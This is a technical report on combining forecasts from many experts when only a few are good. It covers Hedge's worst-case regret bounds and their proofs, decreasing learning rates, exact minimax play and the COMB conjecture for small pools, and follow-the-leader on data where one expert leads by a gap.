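# Combining Expert Forecasts When Only a Few Experts Are Good: Regret Guarantees for Exponential Weights and Methods That Adapt

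## The problem: many forecasters, few of them good

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in statistics and machine learning. In each round, a forecaster sees many other forecasts before making their own. The goal is to finish with a total error close to that of whichever source turns out best. The sources can be people, statistical models or fixed rules such as "tomorrow will be like today". They are all called experts, regardless of skill, and the forecaster who combines their forecasts is called the learner.

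The usual method weights experts by their record, and its best-known guarantee allows for any of them turning out best. In a real pool of a thousand forecasters, most usually have no chance of being the best. It is harder to work out how much a learner can gain from the fact that only a few are good, without knowing in advance which ones.

Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, trace the problem back to work by Hannan and Cover in the 1950s and 1960s. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, date the talk of "experts" to the late 1980s and test the method on football and tennis results.

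### The game

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, explain the game with daily rain forecasts. A round runs like this:

1. In the morning each of N experts states a probability of rain.
2. The learner hears all of them, gives each expert a weight (the weights are never negative and add up to 1), and makes a forecast from the weighted advice.
3. During the day it rains or it stays dry.
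4. In the evening everyone gets a loss, which is the distance between their forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0.

A forecast of 0.7 therefore has a loss of 0.3 on a wet day and 0.7 on a dry one. Other ways of scoring also work, as long as the loss lies between 0 and 1.

The learner can average the forecasts using the weights, or pick one expert at random with probabilities equal to the weights and copy that expert's forecast. Both methods have the same expected loss under the rain score. Under a score like squared error, averaging does at least as well as the random pick in expectation. We can therefore take the learner's loss in round t to be the weighted average of the experts' losses, $\sum_i w_i(t)\,\ell_i(t)$, without understating its expected loss. Here $\ell_i(t)$ is the loss of expert i in round t and $w_i(t)$ is that expert's weight.

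The learner sees the loss of every expert, including those with almost no weight. This makes the problem much easier than one such as choosing medical treatments, where nobody observes what the other treatments would have done for the same patient. Seldin's (2026) textbook, *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, covers that harder version separately, as bandit problems.

An expert's cumulative loss $L_i(T)$ is the sum of its losses over the first T rounds. Regret is the learner's cumulative loss minus that of the best single expert, chosen after the fact:

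$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(t)\,\ell_i(t) \;-\; \min_{i} L_i(T).$$

Comparing the learner with the best expert gives a useful standard even when the source of the data can change. Most of statistics judges a forecasting method by its expected error on a new case, which makes sense if new cases resemble old ones. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, point out that nobody can be sure a pattern in past data will continue, and that expected error on a new case has no fixed meaning once the source of the data can change. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call it fruitless to demand a small total loss on every sequence. Whatever probability the learner states, one of the two outcomes gives it a loss of at least 0.5. But on most sequences that are hopeless for the learner, the experts do badly too. The remaining difficult sequences have a structure that one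 of the experts has caught, and the learner has to notice that expert quickly and follow it.

Regret compares a learner with the best single expert over the whole period. If all the experts are bad, a learner can have tiny regret and still make useless forecasts. Even a learner with zero regret may do much worse than somebody who switched experts at the right moments.

When outcomes or the learner's choices are random, regret is random too, and most results bound its average, the expected regret. Expected regret can be large even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose each expert's loss in each round is a coin flip, 0 or 1. Every learner then has an expected loss of T/2, as does any expert chosen in advance, but Seldin shows that the best of N experts in hindsight loses less than T/2 by about $\sqrt{\tfrac12 T\log N}$, where the logarithm is natural. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds,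 this formula gives 186. It holds in the limit of many experts and many rounds, and a direct normal approximation gives a figure closer to 160. A less demanding measure, pseudo-regret, compares the learner with the expert whose expected total loss is lowest, and in this example it is exactly zero. The results of Bilodeau and colleagues are about expected regret.

### Weighting experts by their past losses

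The standard rule is Hedge, which also goes by the names exponential weights and multiplicative weights. In round t it sets

$$w_i(t) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i(t-1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\eta L_j(t-1)}}.$$

The positive number η is the learning rate. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. At the start, all totals are zero and every expert has weight 1/N. After that, the weights depend only on the differences between totals. If one expert's total is lower than another's by d, its weight is $e^{\eta d}$ times as large.

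Here are two rounds with three experts and η = 1. It rains on the first day and stays dry on the second.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, round 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| Forecast | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.567 |
| Loss (rain) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.433 |
| Weight, round 2 | 0.447 | 0.331 | 0.222 | |
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.479 |
| Loss (dry) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.479 |
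| Total loss | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.912 |
| Weight, round 3 | 0.310 | 0.379 | 0.310 | |

The second-round weights are $e^{-0.1}=0.905$, $e^{-0.4}=0.670$ and $e^{-0.8}=0.449$, each divided by their sum, 2.024. After two days the best expert is B and the regret is 0.912 − 0.7 = 0.212. The learner has a higher total loss than all three experts, because the weight moved towards A just before A's bad day. With a learning rate of 10, A would have held 95% of the weight on day two, and the learner's total loss would have been 1.209. With a rate near zero the total would have been 0.833, but such a learner stays close to the plain average of the pool, which does badly if most of the pool is poor. Much of the theory is about how to set the learning rate.

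When the rate is constant, the formula is equivalent to multiplying each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_i(t)}$ after every round and rescaling. This equivalence fails when the rate changes over time, because the formula applies the current rate to all past losses.

There is another way to arrive at the same weights. Follow-the-regularised-leader, or FTRL, is a family of methods that choose

$$w(t+1) = \arg\min_{w}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(t) + \Phi_t(w)\Big\},$$

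where w ranges over all possible sets of weights. The sum is the loss those weights would have had so far. The second term, $\Phi_t$, is the regulariser, a penalty on extreme weights. Without it the learner would put everything on the current leader and would jump every time the lead changed hands. Hedge is FTRL with the penalty $\Phi_t(w) = -H(w)/\eta$, in which η is the rate for the coming round and $H(w) = -\sum_i w_i\log w_i$ is the entropy of the weights. Entropy is 0 if one expert has all the weight and log k if k experts share it evenly, so the penalty rewards spreading out.

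We can check this with the three-expert example. After the first day, putting all the weight on A scores 0.1 on the FTRL criterion. Equal weights score 0.433 − 1.099 = −0.665. The Hedge weights score 0.355 − 1.060 = −0.705, and no other weights score lower. *Optimizing the Preconditioner* (2026) gives a slightly more general version, which penalizes distance from some starting weights, so a learner can favour certain experts from the outset. Equal starting weights give the formula above. The FTRL view is useful because the penalty can be changed, which is how Bilodeau and colleagues improve on Hedge.

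The idea of shrinking experts' weights grew out of the Halving Algorithm, which takes a majority vote and discards every expert that has ever been wrong. If one expert in 1,000 never errs, the algorithm makes at most nine mistakes, since each mistake removes at least half of the remaining voters. If no expert is perfect, it eventually has no voters left. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a revision of work from 1989, solved this problem by multiplying an expert's weight by a fixed factor below 1 each time it errs. Vovk, in *Aggregating strategies* (1990), generalised both their algorithm and Bayesian updating. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the rule to any bounded loss and named it Hedge. They illustrate it with a gambler who splits a fixed stake among friends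 in every race according to how well each has been doing.

Hedge is simple but not exactly optimal. Calder and Drenska study a version of the game that stops at a random time, where the optimal regret has an explicit formula only for up to five experts. They prove that with six or more experts, no adversary strategy based only on a fixed pattern of ranks is optimal throughout. For large pools, theorists mostly settle for regret bounds that are optimal up to constant factors.

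### Three meanings of "few good experts"

Sometimes one expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least a fixed gap, say 0.1, in every round. Conditions may change between rounds as long as this gap holds. The best expert can still fall behind for a while through bad luck, and the learner's only difficulty is identifying it. Once the learner has put nearly all its weight on that expert, regret barely grows.

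Other pools contain several experts who could each be the best, depending on conditions. One forecaster may be strongest in settled summer weather and another during winter storms. Bilodeau and colleagues call these the effective experts, and this report calls them contenders. A contender is an expert that could have the lowest expected loss in some round. N0 is the number of contenders, and the gap Δ0 is the smallest amount by which the expected loss of any expert who is not a contender exceeds the best in the round. The conditions can change in any order, even in reaction to the learner's earlier forecasts, and the learner does not know who the contenders are. The learner is still compared with one expert over the whole period, so it benefits from finding the best contender overall and does not have to predict the changes. This setting reduces to a single expert ahead by a gap when N0 =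 1, and it assumes nothing when N0 = N, because every expert is then a contender.

The phrase can also mean that some fraction of the pool ends up doing well. This definition uses only final totals, without probabilities or a gap. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if one expert in a pool of N makes at most m mistakes, their algorithm makes at most a constant times (log N + m) mistakes. If k experts each make at most m mistakes, log N shrinks to log(N/k). In a pool of 1,000, the logarithm is 6.9 for one good expert and 2.3 for a hundred. Freund and Schapire give a similar bound for any group of experts, which depends on the group's share of the starting weight and its worst member's loss. Quantile regret, which compares the learner with the expert at a given rank in the pool, builds on these bounds.

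A small set of contenders is different from a small fraction of good performers, though the two are easy to confuse. The learner's long-run task gets easier with fewer contenders, because fewer experts remain hard to tell apart, and the relevant quantity is log N0. The task gets harder when a smaller fraction of the experts performs well, and the relevant quantity is then log(N/k). For five experts out of a thousand, log 5 is 1.6 and log(1,000/5) is 5.3.

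### A running example

Suppose N = 1,000 forecasters state the chance of rain each day, with N0 = 5 contenders and a gap of Δ0 = 0.1. Which of the five is best can change with the weather. On a day when the best forecaster has an expected loss of 0.20, each of the 995 non-contenders has an expected loss of at least 0.30. Over 1,000 days, any given non-contender should fall at least 100 behind the best contender in total loss.

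The 995 other experts can hold most of the weight even after their individual weights become small, because there are so many of them. The five contenders start with only 0.5% of the weight. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and, after 1,000 days, the contenders have equal totals and everyone else is exactly 100 behind. Each non-contender then has $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of a contender's weight, but together the non-contenders still hold 57% of the total. If the gap keeps growing at the same rate, their share is below 1% after 2,000 days. A higher learning rate would reduce their share sooner, but it would also make the learner swing more between the five contenders whenever one had a lucky week.

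## What exponential weights guarantees in the worst case

Hedge has a regret guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. Take N experts whose losses lie between 0 and 1, and run Hedge for T rounds with the constant learning rate $\eta=\sqrt{8\log N/T}$. On every possible sequence of losses,

$$R(T)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\log N}.$$

The guarantee holds even if an opponent sees the learner's weights each day before choosing the losses. In the running example, with 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 days, the learning rate is 0.074 and the regret bound is 186 units of loss, or less than 0.02 a day.

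### Proof of the bound

The proof follows a single number, the total weight before rescaling:

$$W_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\eta L_i(t)}.$$

The total weight $W$ starts at $W_0=N$ and falls as the experts' losses add up. It falls a lot whenever the learner has a large loss, but it can never fall below the best expert's weight, which limits the learner's total loss.

1. Write $L^*$ for the best expert's total loss. The sum $W_T$ contains the term $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and all its other terms are positive, so $\log(W_T/W_0)\ge-\eta L^*-\log N$.
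2. In round t, expert i's term shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta\ell_i(t)}$. Expert i's share of $W_{t-1}$ is exactly its Hedge weight, so $W_t/W_{t-1}=\sum_i w_i(t)\,e^{-\eta\ell_i(t)}$.
3. Write $\hat\ell(t)$ for the learner's loss in round t. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials, gives $\log(W_t/W_{t-1})\le-\eta\,\hat\ell(t)+\eta^2/8$.
4. Adding this up over all rounds gives $\log(W_T/W_0)\le-\eta\hat L+\eta^2T/8$, where $\hat L$ is the learner's total loss. Putting this together with step 1 and dividing by η leaves

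$$R(T)=\hat L-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\log N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

5. Raising η shrinks $\log N/\eta$ and enlarges $\eta T/8$. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at $\eta=\sqrt{8\log N/T}$. Each is then $\sqrt{T\log N/8}$, and together they make $\sqrt{(T/2)\log N}$.

The term $\log N/\eta$ arises because the best expert starts with only $1/N$ of the weight, and $\eta T/8$ accounts for the loss from reacting to noise. In the running example, each term comes to 93.

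The three-expert example from the previous section had η = 1 and lasted two days, so the regret bound is 1.099 + 0.25 = 1.349. The actual regret was 0.212. On the first day W fell from 3 to 2.024, so its logarithm fell by 0.394, which is more than the minimum fall of 0.433 − 0.125 = 0.308 that Hoeffding's lemma guarantees.

The lemma has a short proof, which also shows where the bound is loose. Let $f(s)=\log\sum_i w_i e^{-s\ell_i}$ for one round. Then $f(0)=0$, and the slope of $f$ at 0 is minus the learner's loss $\hat\ell$. The second derivative at $s$ is the variance of the experts' losses under weights proportional to $w_ie^{-s\ell_i}$. The losses lie between 0 and 1, so this variance is at most 1/4, and Taylor's theorem gives $f(\eta)\le-\eta\hat\ell+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\cdot\tfrac14$. The variance reaches 1/4 only when half the weight is on experts with loss 0 and half on experts with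 loss 1. On a day when all experts have the same loss, the learner has that loss too, so its regret doesn't grow. The figure of 186 therefore covers the case where the experts disagree as sharply as possible on all 10,000 days.

Seldin leaves the proof with Hoeffding's lemma as an exercise and first uses the inequality $e^x\le1+x+x^2/2$ for negative x to prove a bound twice as large, $\sqrt{2T\log N}$. This cruder proof has the advantage of keeping the squared losses in the bound. A loss between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the regret is at most $\log N/\eta$ plus η/2 times the learner's own total loss. If the learner knows in advance that some expert will lose only about 100 over the 10,000 days, setting η = 0.3 keeps the regret to at most 45.

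### When nobody knows how long the game will last

The best constant learning rate depends on T, the number of rounds. If the learner sets the rate for 10,000 rounds and the game lasts 40,000, the regret bound is 465 instead of 372 with the best rate. If the game stops after 1,000 rounds, the bound is 102 instead of 59.

One remedy is the doubling trick. The learner runs Hedge for 1 round, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, starting each block with equal weights and a learning rate suited to the block's length. Seldin shows that this multiplies the known-horizon bound by at most 3.41, which gives a bound of 634 in the running example. Each restart also discards everything the learner has learned.

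Letting the rate fall over time works better. This is Decreasing Hedge, which uses a rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ in round t. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, give the standard bound for any decreasing sequence of rates:

$$R(T)\;\le\;\frac{\log N}{\eta_T}+\frac18\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\log N/t}$ the right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{T\log N}$, and this holds for every T at once.

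The proof needs only one new idea. Instead of W, follow the "soft minimum" of the experts' totals,

$$M_\eta(t)=-\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\eta L_i(t)}\Big).$$

The soft minimum of the experts' total losses, $-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}$, lies between the smallest total and the average total, and is at most $\log N/\eta$ above the smallest. By steps 2 and 3, round $t$ raises it by at least $\hat\ell(t)-\eta_t/8$. Lowering $\eta$ between rounds moves it towards the average, which can only raise it further. After $T$ rounds it is therefore at least $\hat L-\tfrac18\sum_t\eta_t$ and at most $L^*+\log N/\eta_T$, so the regret $\hat L-L^*$ is at most $\log N/\eta_T+\tfrac18\sum_t\eta_t$.

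For the running example this gives 263, which is √2 times 186. Since $\log N^2=2\log N$, not knowing T increases the bound as much as squaring the number of experts would. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) still listed this factor of √2 as the best known for a learner that does not know T in advance.

The minimum extra regret from not knowing T depends on the number of experts, N. For two experts, *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best possible bound without a known horizon is about $0.653\sqrt t$ at every time t. A learner who knows T can hold the regret to about $0.399\sqrt T$, so not knowing T adds 64%. The percentage increase tends to zero as N grows. Calder and Drenska report a 2026 algorithm by Cai and colleagues whose regret at every time t is at most $\sqrt{(t/2)\log N}$ times a factor that exceeds 1 by an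 amount of order $\sqrt{\log\log N/\log N}$. That expression is still 0.53 at N = 1,000, before an unspecified constant, so the result gives no useful figure for a pool of that size.

### Why no method can do much better

The coin-flip game from the previous section, in which every learner expects to lose T/2, shows that the bound is close to the best possible. Each expert's total is approximately normal, with mean T/2 and standard deviation $\sqrt T/2$. The chance that a normal variable falls more than x standard deviations below its mean is roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$. Among N experts, the luckiest one should therefore be about where $N e^{-x^2/2}=1$, which is $x=\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations below the mean. In units of loss this is

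$$\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\cdot\sqrt{2\log N}=\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\log N},$$

the same expression as Hedge's upper bound.

For 1,000 experts, this estimate puts the luckiest one 3.72 standard deviations below the mean, but the true average for 1,000 normal draws is 3.24, or 162 units of loss after 10,000 rounds. Every learner's regret averages 162 over the coin-flip sequences, so it must be at least 162 on some sequence. Hedge guarantees regret of at most 186, so no method's guarantee can be more than about 13% lower at this size. This percentage gap vanishes as N and T grow.

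The rate is the same when one expert really is better by a tiny margin as when the best expert is merely the luckiest and nobody could have picked it in advance. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that when the margin is of order $\sqrt{\log N/T}$, about 0.026 a day in the running example, a learner cannot identify the better expert from the data in time. Every learner can then face a regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ even against the expert with the lowest expected loss. The constant in their proof (1/256) is too small to give a useful number, but the proof does establish the rate. With a larger margin, the regret can stay bounded however long the game lasts.

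### What poor experts cost

The pool size enters the bound only through $\sqrt{\log N}$, which makes extra experts cheap. Here is the bound for 10,000 rounds:

| Pool | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| The 5 contenders alone | 90 |
| 1,000 experts | 186 |
| 2,000 experts | 195 |
| 1,000,000 experts | 263 |

Adding 1,000 forecasters to the pool of 1,000 raises the regret bound by about 9 units over 10,000 days, even if all of them are useless. But regret is measured against the best expert in the pool, so if one newcomer's total loss is more than 9 units below the old best's, or 0.0009 a day on average, the guarantee on the learner's own total loss improves.

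The bound depends on the number of experts, regardless of whether they differ. If we duplicate every forecaster in a pool of 1,000 and keep the same learning rate, Hedge makes the same forecasts and has the same regret, but the bound now contains log 2,000 instead of log 1,000. The coin-flip argument does not contradict this, because it requires experts whose luck is independent.

However, adding the first few hundred experts raises the bound considerably, and the 995 non-contenders together more than double it, from 90 to 186. A learner with only the five contenders is guaranteed an average regret of at most 0.009 a day after 10,000 days. With all 1,000 experts, the same guarantee takes about 43,000 days, because the time needed is proportional to log N and log 1,000 is 4.3 times log 5.

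The bound of 186 is nearly tight in the worst case, because when losses are coin flips, any of the 1,000 experts could turn out best. In the running example, 995 of the experts are at least 0.1 worse than the best one every day, but the proof above doesn't use this. A learner who knew which five were good could ignore the rest and get a bound of 90.

### Exact play with a handful of experts

The minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret any learner can achieve, is known exactly for small pools. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, built on Thomas Cover's 1965 solution for two experts to solve the game for three. They count gains instead of losses, so an expert gains 1 or 0 in each round and the best expert has the highest total.

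They show that an optimal opponent can give all experts the same expected gain in every round, whatever has happened so far. Every learner then has the same expected gain, so the expected regret is the expected gap between the leader's total and the average total. While one expert leads alone, both totals rise by the same expected amount and the expected regret does not change. It grows only when two or more experts share the lead, because the top total then rises if any one of them gains. The opponent therefore tries to make the second-placed expert catch up with the leader as often as possible.

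With two experts, the opponent flips a coin each round to decide which of them gains 1. The learner does best by following each expert with the probability that it would finish ahead if the coin flips continued. The regret after $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, or about 40 after 10,000 rounds.

The formula is simplest if the game ends at random, with a fixed probability δ after each round. The learner then follows an expert who is d points behind with probability $\tfrac12\xi^d$, where ξ is about $1-\sqrt{2\delta}$. If the game lasts 10,000 rounds on average, the learner has a 25% chance of following an expert who is 50 points behind and a 3% chance of following one who is 200 behind. Hedge instead uses the probability $1/(1+e^{\eta d})$, and no learning rate η makes the two formulas agree at both d = 1 and d = 2. Gravin and colleagues prove that even a mixture of Hedge learners with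 different rates cannot reproduce the optimal play.

*Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) cites a later result by Gravin, Peres and Sivan that, for any number of experts, an opponent can push Hedge's regret as close as desired to $\sqrt{(T/2)\log N}$ as T grows. The bound therefore describes Hedge's actual worst-case regret, and with few experts the best possible method does clearly better. The table gives the leading-order values for a known horizon of 10,000 rounds.

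| Experts | Best possible | Hedge | Hedge's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 59 | 48% |
| 3 | 53 | 74 | 39% |
| 4 | 63 | 83 | 33% |
| 5 | 69 | 90 | 30% |
| 1,000 | at least 162 | 186 | at most 15% |

### The COMB conjecture

For three experts, the optimal opponent flips a coin to decide whether the leader gains or the other two do. Gravin and colleagues wrote a program to compute optimal play for larger pools, and its output suggested a pattern. The opponent ranks the experts by their totals so far, then flips a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked experts each gain 1. They called this opponent COMB and conjectured that it is optimal for every number of experts in the limit of a long game.

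Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020), in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*, proved the conjecture for four experts when the game ends at a random time. For five experts, Chase (2019), in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*, had already found strong evidence that COMB is not optimal, by comparing it by computer with a strategy that puts ranks 1 and 3 in one team and ranks 2, 4 and 5 in the other.

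The theory caught up in 2026. It rests on a result by Drenska and Kohn that a long game behaves like a partial differential equation. The solution of the equation gives the regret from any position, and its slopes give the learner's best weights. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, solved this equation for five experts with a random ending. Chase's pattern, {1, 3} against {2, 4, 5}, is optimal in every position. COMB matches it only when the top two experts are level with each other and the third and fourth are also level. Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos reached the same formula independently in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (2026). For a known horizon, Calder and Drenska (2026), in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, found the same optimal pattern and a minimax regret of

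$$\frac{45\,\pi^{3/2}}{256\sqrt2}\sqrt T\approx0.692\sqrt T.$$

They checked the main theorems in the Lean proof assistant.

These results do not quite refute the conjecture as Gravin and colleagues stated it, because their game starts with all experts tied, one of the positions where COMB is optimal in the equation. A refutation must show that play moves away from such positions often enough to matter. Calder and Drenska announce a proof of this for five or more experts in a paper still in preparation.

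With six or more experts, no fixed pattern of ranks is optimal in every position, as the previous section mentioned. The argument works by elimination:

- When the lowest-ranked experts are far behind, they hardly matter, so the first five entries of an optimal pattern must themselves be optimal for five experts. This forces ranks 1 and 3 into one team and ranks 2, 4 and 5 into the other.
- When one expert is far ahead, an optimal pattern can put at most one other expert in the leader's team. The only candidate left is {1, 3} against everyone else.
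- This candidate fails in positions where three experts share a large lead over the rest.

The opponent gains nothing by choosing at random among several fixed patterns or by changing the pattern with the time remaining. With six experts, the opponent's optimal strategy must depend on the sizes of the leads, and nobody has yet described it. The exact regret for six experts is also unknown. In a game that ends at random after 10,000 rounds on average, the regret is 61.3 for five experts, and the best lower and upper bounds for six are 61.5 and 70.6.

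### Constants and rates

Regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ is unavoidable in the worst case, and Hedge achieves it, so exact play cannot improve the rate. For very large pools, Hedge's constant of $1/\sqrt2$ is also the best possible. Exact play improves the constant for small pools, but it can require far more computation than Hedge, which needs one multiplication per expert per round. The program of Gravin and colleagues needs a table with on the order of $T^N$ entries, which is $10^{20}$ for five experts and 10,000 rounds. The new five-expert formula avoids the table, but there is no such formula for six experts.

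In the running example, a smaller pool would also save more than a better constant. Knowing which five experts are the contenders would lower Hedge's worst-case regret from 186 to 90. Playing optimally against those five instead of using Hedge would lower it further, to 69.

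## One expert better than the rest by a fixed gap

In the coin-flip game all experts are equally good, and the best one is merely lucky. Regret can be much smaller when one expert really is better. The standard model of this case makes two assumptions:

- Each round's losses are a fresh random draw from one unknown distribution, independent of earlier rounds. Losses within a round may still be correlated, as they usually are among forecasters who read the same weather maps.
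- One expert has a lower expected loss than every other expert, by at least a gap Δ.

In this section's version of the running example, one forecaster has an expected loss of, say, 0.2, and the other 999 have expected losses of 0.3 or more.

Most of the results concern pseudo-regret, which is measured against the expert with the lowest expected loss. Expected regret is slightly larger because another expert sometimes finishes ahead by chance. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the difference is at most 1.1/Δ once T exceeds 4 log N/Δ². In the example, the difference is at most 11 units of loss after about 2,800 rounds.

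### Following the leader

With a clear gap, the obvious rule is to copy the expert with the lowest total loss so far. This rule, called follow-the-leader, splits the weight evenly among experts tied for the lowest loss and is the limit of Hedge as the learning rate goes to infinity.

Its regret under the two assumptions stays bounded however long the game lasts. After t rounds, the best expert is expected to be ahead of any given rival by at least Δt. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, so the chance that the rival is level or ahead is at most $e^{-t\Delta^2/2}$. The chance that any of the N − 1 rivals is level or ahead is therefore below $Ne^{-t\Delta^2/2}$, which falls below 1 after $2\log N/\Delta^2$ rounds. If every rival is exactly Δ worse than the best expert, each round spent following a rival adds Δ to the regret on average.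 The rounds up to that point add at most $2\log N/\Delta$, and all later rounds together add about 2/Δ, because the chance of following a rival shrinks exponentially. In the running example, the total is 138 + 20 = 158.

When the other experts are worse than the best one by different amounts, the rate is still log N/Δ. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, credit this result to Degenne and Perchet (2016).

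Kotłowski's *On Minimaxity of Follow the Leader Strategy in the Stochastic Setting* assumes that every loss is 0 or 1 and that the experts' losses are also independent of one another. Follow-the-leader then has the lowest expected regret among all rules that depend only on the experts' records and not on their names. This holds for every set of error probabilities, even if the learner knows the probabilities but not which expert has which. For losses between 0 and 1, the rule needs a small change to be minimax optimal. The learner first randomly rounds each loss to 0 or 1, so that a loss of 0.3, for example, becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

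Without the assumption of random data, follow-the-leader can fail completely. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give an example with two experts whose losses alternate:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader before the round | tie | B | A | B | A |
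| Loss of follow-the-leader | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The leader always does badly in the next round. After 10,000 rounds, each expert has lost about 5,000 and follow-the-leader has lost about 10,000, so its regret is about 5,000. Hedge's regret on the same data is at most 59.

De Rooij and colleagues also prove that the regret of follow-the-leader is at most the number of times another expert overtakes the leader. This happens in almost every round of the alternating example, but only finitely often on independent data with a gap.

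### Hedge with a falling learning rate

Hedge is safe on alternating data, and the question is how much it gives up on easy data. For Decreasing Hedge the answer is very little. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that with the rate $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\log N/t}$ its pseudo-regret at every T is at most

$$\frac{4\log N+25}{\Delta}.$$

The learner does not need to know Δ, or even that there is a gap. The same learning rate also gives the worst-case bound of $\sqrt{T\log N}$, so the smaller of the two bounds always applies. In the running example, the gap bound stays at 526 and becomes the smaller one after about 40,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the worst-case bound is 2,628.

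The result was unexpected because Decreasing Hedge lowers its learning rate towards zero regardless of the data. Earlier methods with both guarantees used the losses to set the rate, and stopped lowering it when the losses suggested the data were easy. Decreasing Hedge does not need this adjustment, because the best expert's lead grows in proportion to $t$ while the rate falls only as $1/\sqrt t$. The weights depend on the product of the two, which still grows as $\sqrt t$.

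The proof splits the game into two phases.

1. The early phase lasts $8\log N/\Delta^2$ rounds, or about 5,500 in the example. Here the worst-case bound is enough, and it limits the regret to about $2.8\log N/\Delta$, or 195.
2. In the late phase, a rival should be at least Δt behind. Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of at most $e^{-t\Delta^2/8}$ that it is less than half its expected distance behind.
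3. A rival that is at least Δt/2 behind has a weight of at most $e^{-\eta_t\Delta t/2}=e^{-\Delta\sqrt{t\log N}}$.
4. There are N − 1 rivals, so both exponentials pick up a factor of nearly N. By the end of the early phase they are small enough to cancel it. Summed over all later rounds, what remains costs at most 25/Δ.

Bounding the early phase separately keeps the dependence on N logarithmic. Adding up the rivals' contributions one by one from the first round would give a bound of order N/Δ, which is 10,000 in the example. The argument also needs a high enough learning rate. After roughly $\log N/\Delta^2$ rounds the data are enough to identify the best expert, and with a rate of order $\sqrt{\log N/t}$ the rivals' total weight starts to vanish at about the same time, whatever the gap is.

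No method can improve on the order of log N/Δ. For any learner, any gap below 1/4 and at least four experts, Mourtada and Gaïffas construct independent data on which the pseudo-regret is at least

$$\frac{\log N}{256\,\Delta}$$

once T reaches $\log N/(16\Delta^2)$. The construction hides one good expert, who errs with probability 1/2 − Δ, among experts who err with probability 1/2. One round of losses provides at most 4Δ² units of information about who the good expert is, and picking one expert out of N takes about log N units. Until enough rounds have passed, any learner is likely to spend much of its weight on the wrong experts, at a cost of Δ per round.

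In the running example, the formula gives only 0.27. The proof rounds loosely, and repeating it with exact values for N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1 raises this to about 3.5. The best possible guarantee for pools of this kind is therefore between about 3.5 and 158, the guarantee for follow-the-leader.

### Fixed learning rates on easy data

Hedge with the fixed rate $\eta=\sqrt{8\log N/T}$ has the better worst-case bound, but on easy data it does much worse than Decreasing Hedge.

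To see why, suppose every loss equals its mean, so the best forecaster loses 0.2 each day and the other 999 lose 0.3. After t days, each of the others has $e^{-0.1\eta t}$ times the best forecaster's weight. The best forecaster holds half of the total weight when $0.1\,\eta t$ reaches log N ≈ 6.9.

With the decreasing rate, $0.1\,\eta_t t=0.2\sqrt{t\log N}$, which reaches 6.9 after about 170 days. If all the weight moved to the best expert then, the regret would be 0.1 × 170 = 17. The weight actually moves gradually, and the regret is about 19. With the fixed rate for T = 1,000,000, η is 0.0074, so $0.1\,\eta t$ reaches 6.9 after about 9,300 days, and the regret is about 930.

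| Version of Hedge | Days until the best forecaster has half the weight | Regret after 1,000,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing rate | 170 | 19 |
| Fixed rate for T = 1,000,000 | 9,300 | 930 |
| Doubling trick | 6,700 after the last restart | 2,300 |

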